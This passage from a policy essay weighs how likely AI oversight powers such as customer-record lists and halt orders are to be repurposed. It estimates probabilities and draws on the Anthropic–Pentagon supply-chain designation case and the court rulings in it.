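No past class fits AI oversight bodies perfectly. No earlier inspector examined a product that could write a newspaper column, and the spread in the table reflects that difference. But a customer list is the same kind of record whatever the customers are buying, so past cases are still useful for comparison. A legislator who refuses to choose a class still has to decide whether to grant the power, and will fall back on whichever example comes to mind.

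Another objection is that AI makes data easier to reuse, so old rates are too low. The uses of the Social Security number multiplied once computers made it easy to adopt, which supports this objection. Software that can read thousands of incident reports and match them to other files could have a similar effect. Anthropic told the Pentagon that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". If AI doubled the yearly rate for customer records, the ten-year chance for that power would rise from 40 to 64 percent, and the chance for the three powers together from 49 to 69 percent. AI could also make it easier for auditors to check every search of a database, although that helps only if somebody gives them access.

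Others think the old rates are too high, because a new law can include limits that older ones lacked. Halving the yearly rate for customer records would lower the combined figure to 34 percent. But legal limits alone have a mixed record. The older supply-chain law required Hegseth to determine in writing that no milder measure would work, and to explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered. According to the district court, he supplied only boilerplate and sent six identical letters that left out the explanation. The official negotiating the contract provided the risk assessment, which was supposed to come from the intelligence under secretary.

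Those limits didn't stop the designation, but they helped a judge strike it down under that law six months later. Limits on what a body can physically obtain are probably stronger. A regulator that tests a model on the company's own computers and keeps only the scores can't later hand over the model or its users' conversations.

The last objection, that we learn little from frequency without severity, is correct. Suppose the misuse of customer records would typically do $10 million of damage and the misuse of an order to halt $1 billion. A 40 percent chance of the first has an expected cost of $4 million, while a 5 percent chance of the second has an expected cost of $50 million. The larger amount is plausible, since Anthropic presented evidence that the Pentagon's designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Clearinghouse's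 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to a person whom immigration officers find through a customer list.

### Fear of the power and fear of its absence

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility. Judge Henderson similarly argued in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a company becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks a protection against foreign spies has become a potential means of coercion.

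The appeals judges saw much less danger. In April they refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job.

Supporters of oversight also worry about what happens if nobody holds these powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs rather than having to trust institutions. Somebody therefore needs enough access to verify those outputs. Supporters also argue that if nobody can ever trace a harmful agent to its owner, the owner has immunity.

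This second worry is reasonable, but it supports some powers much better than others. Checking a developer's safety claims requires access to its models and incident reports, and these powers had the lower chances of being repurposed in the worked estimate. It seldom requires a permanent list of everyone who rents a computer. That list has to be justified by the dangerous customers it would catch, and a legislature could ask how many that would be before accepting the largest risk in the table.
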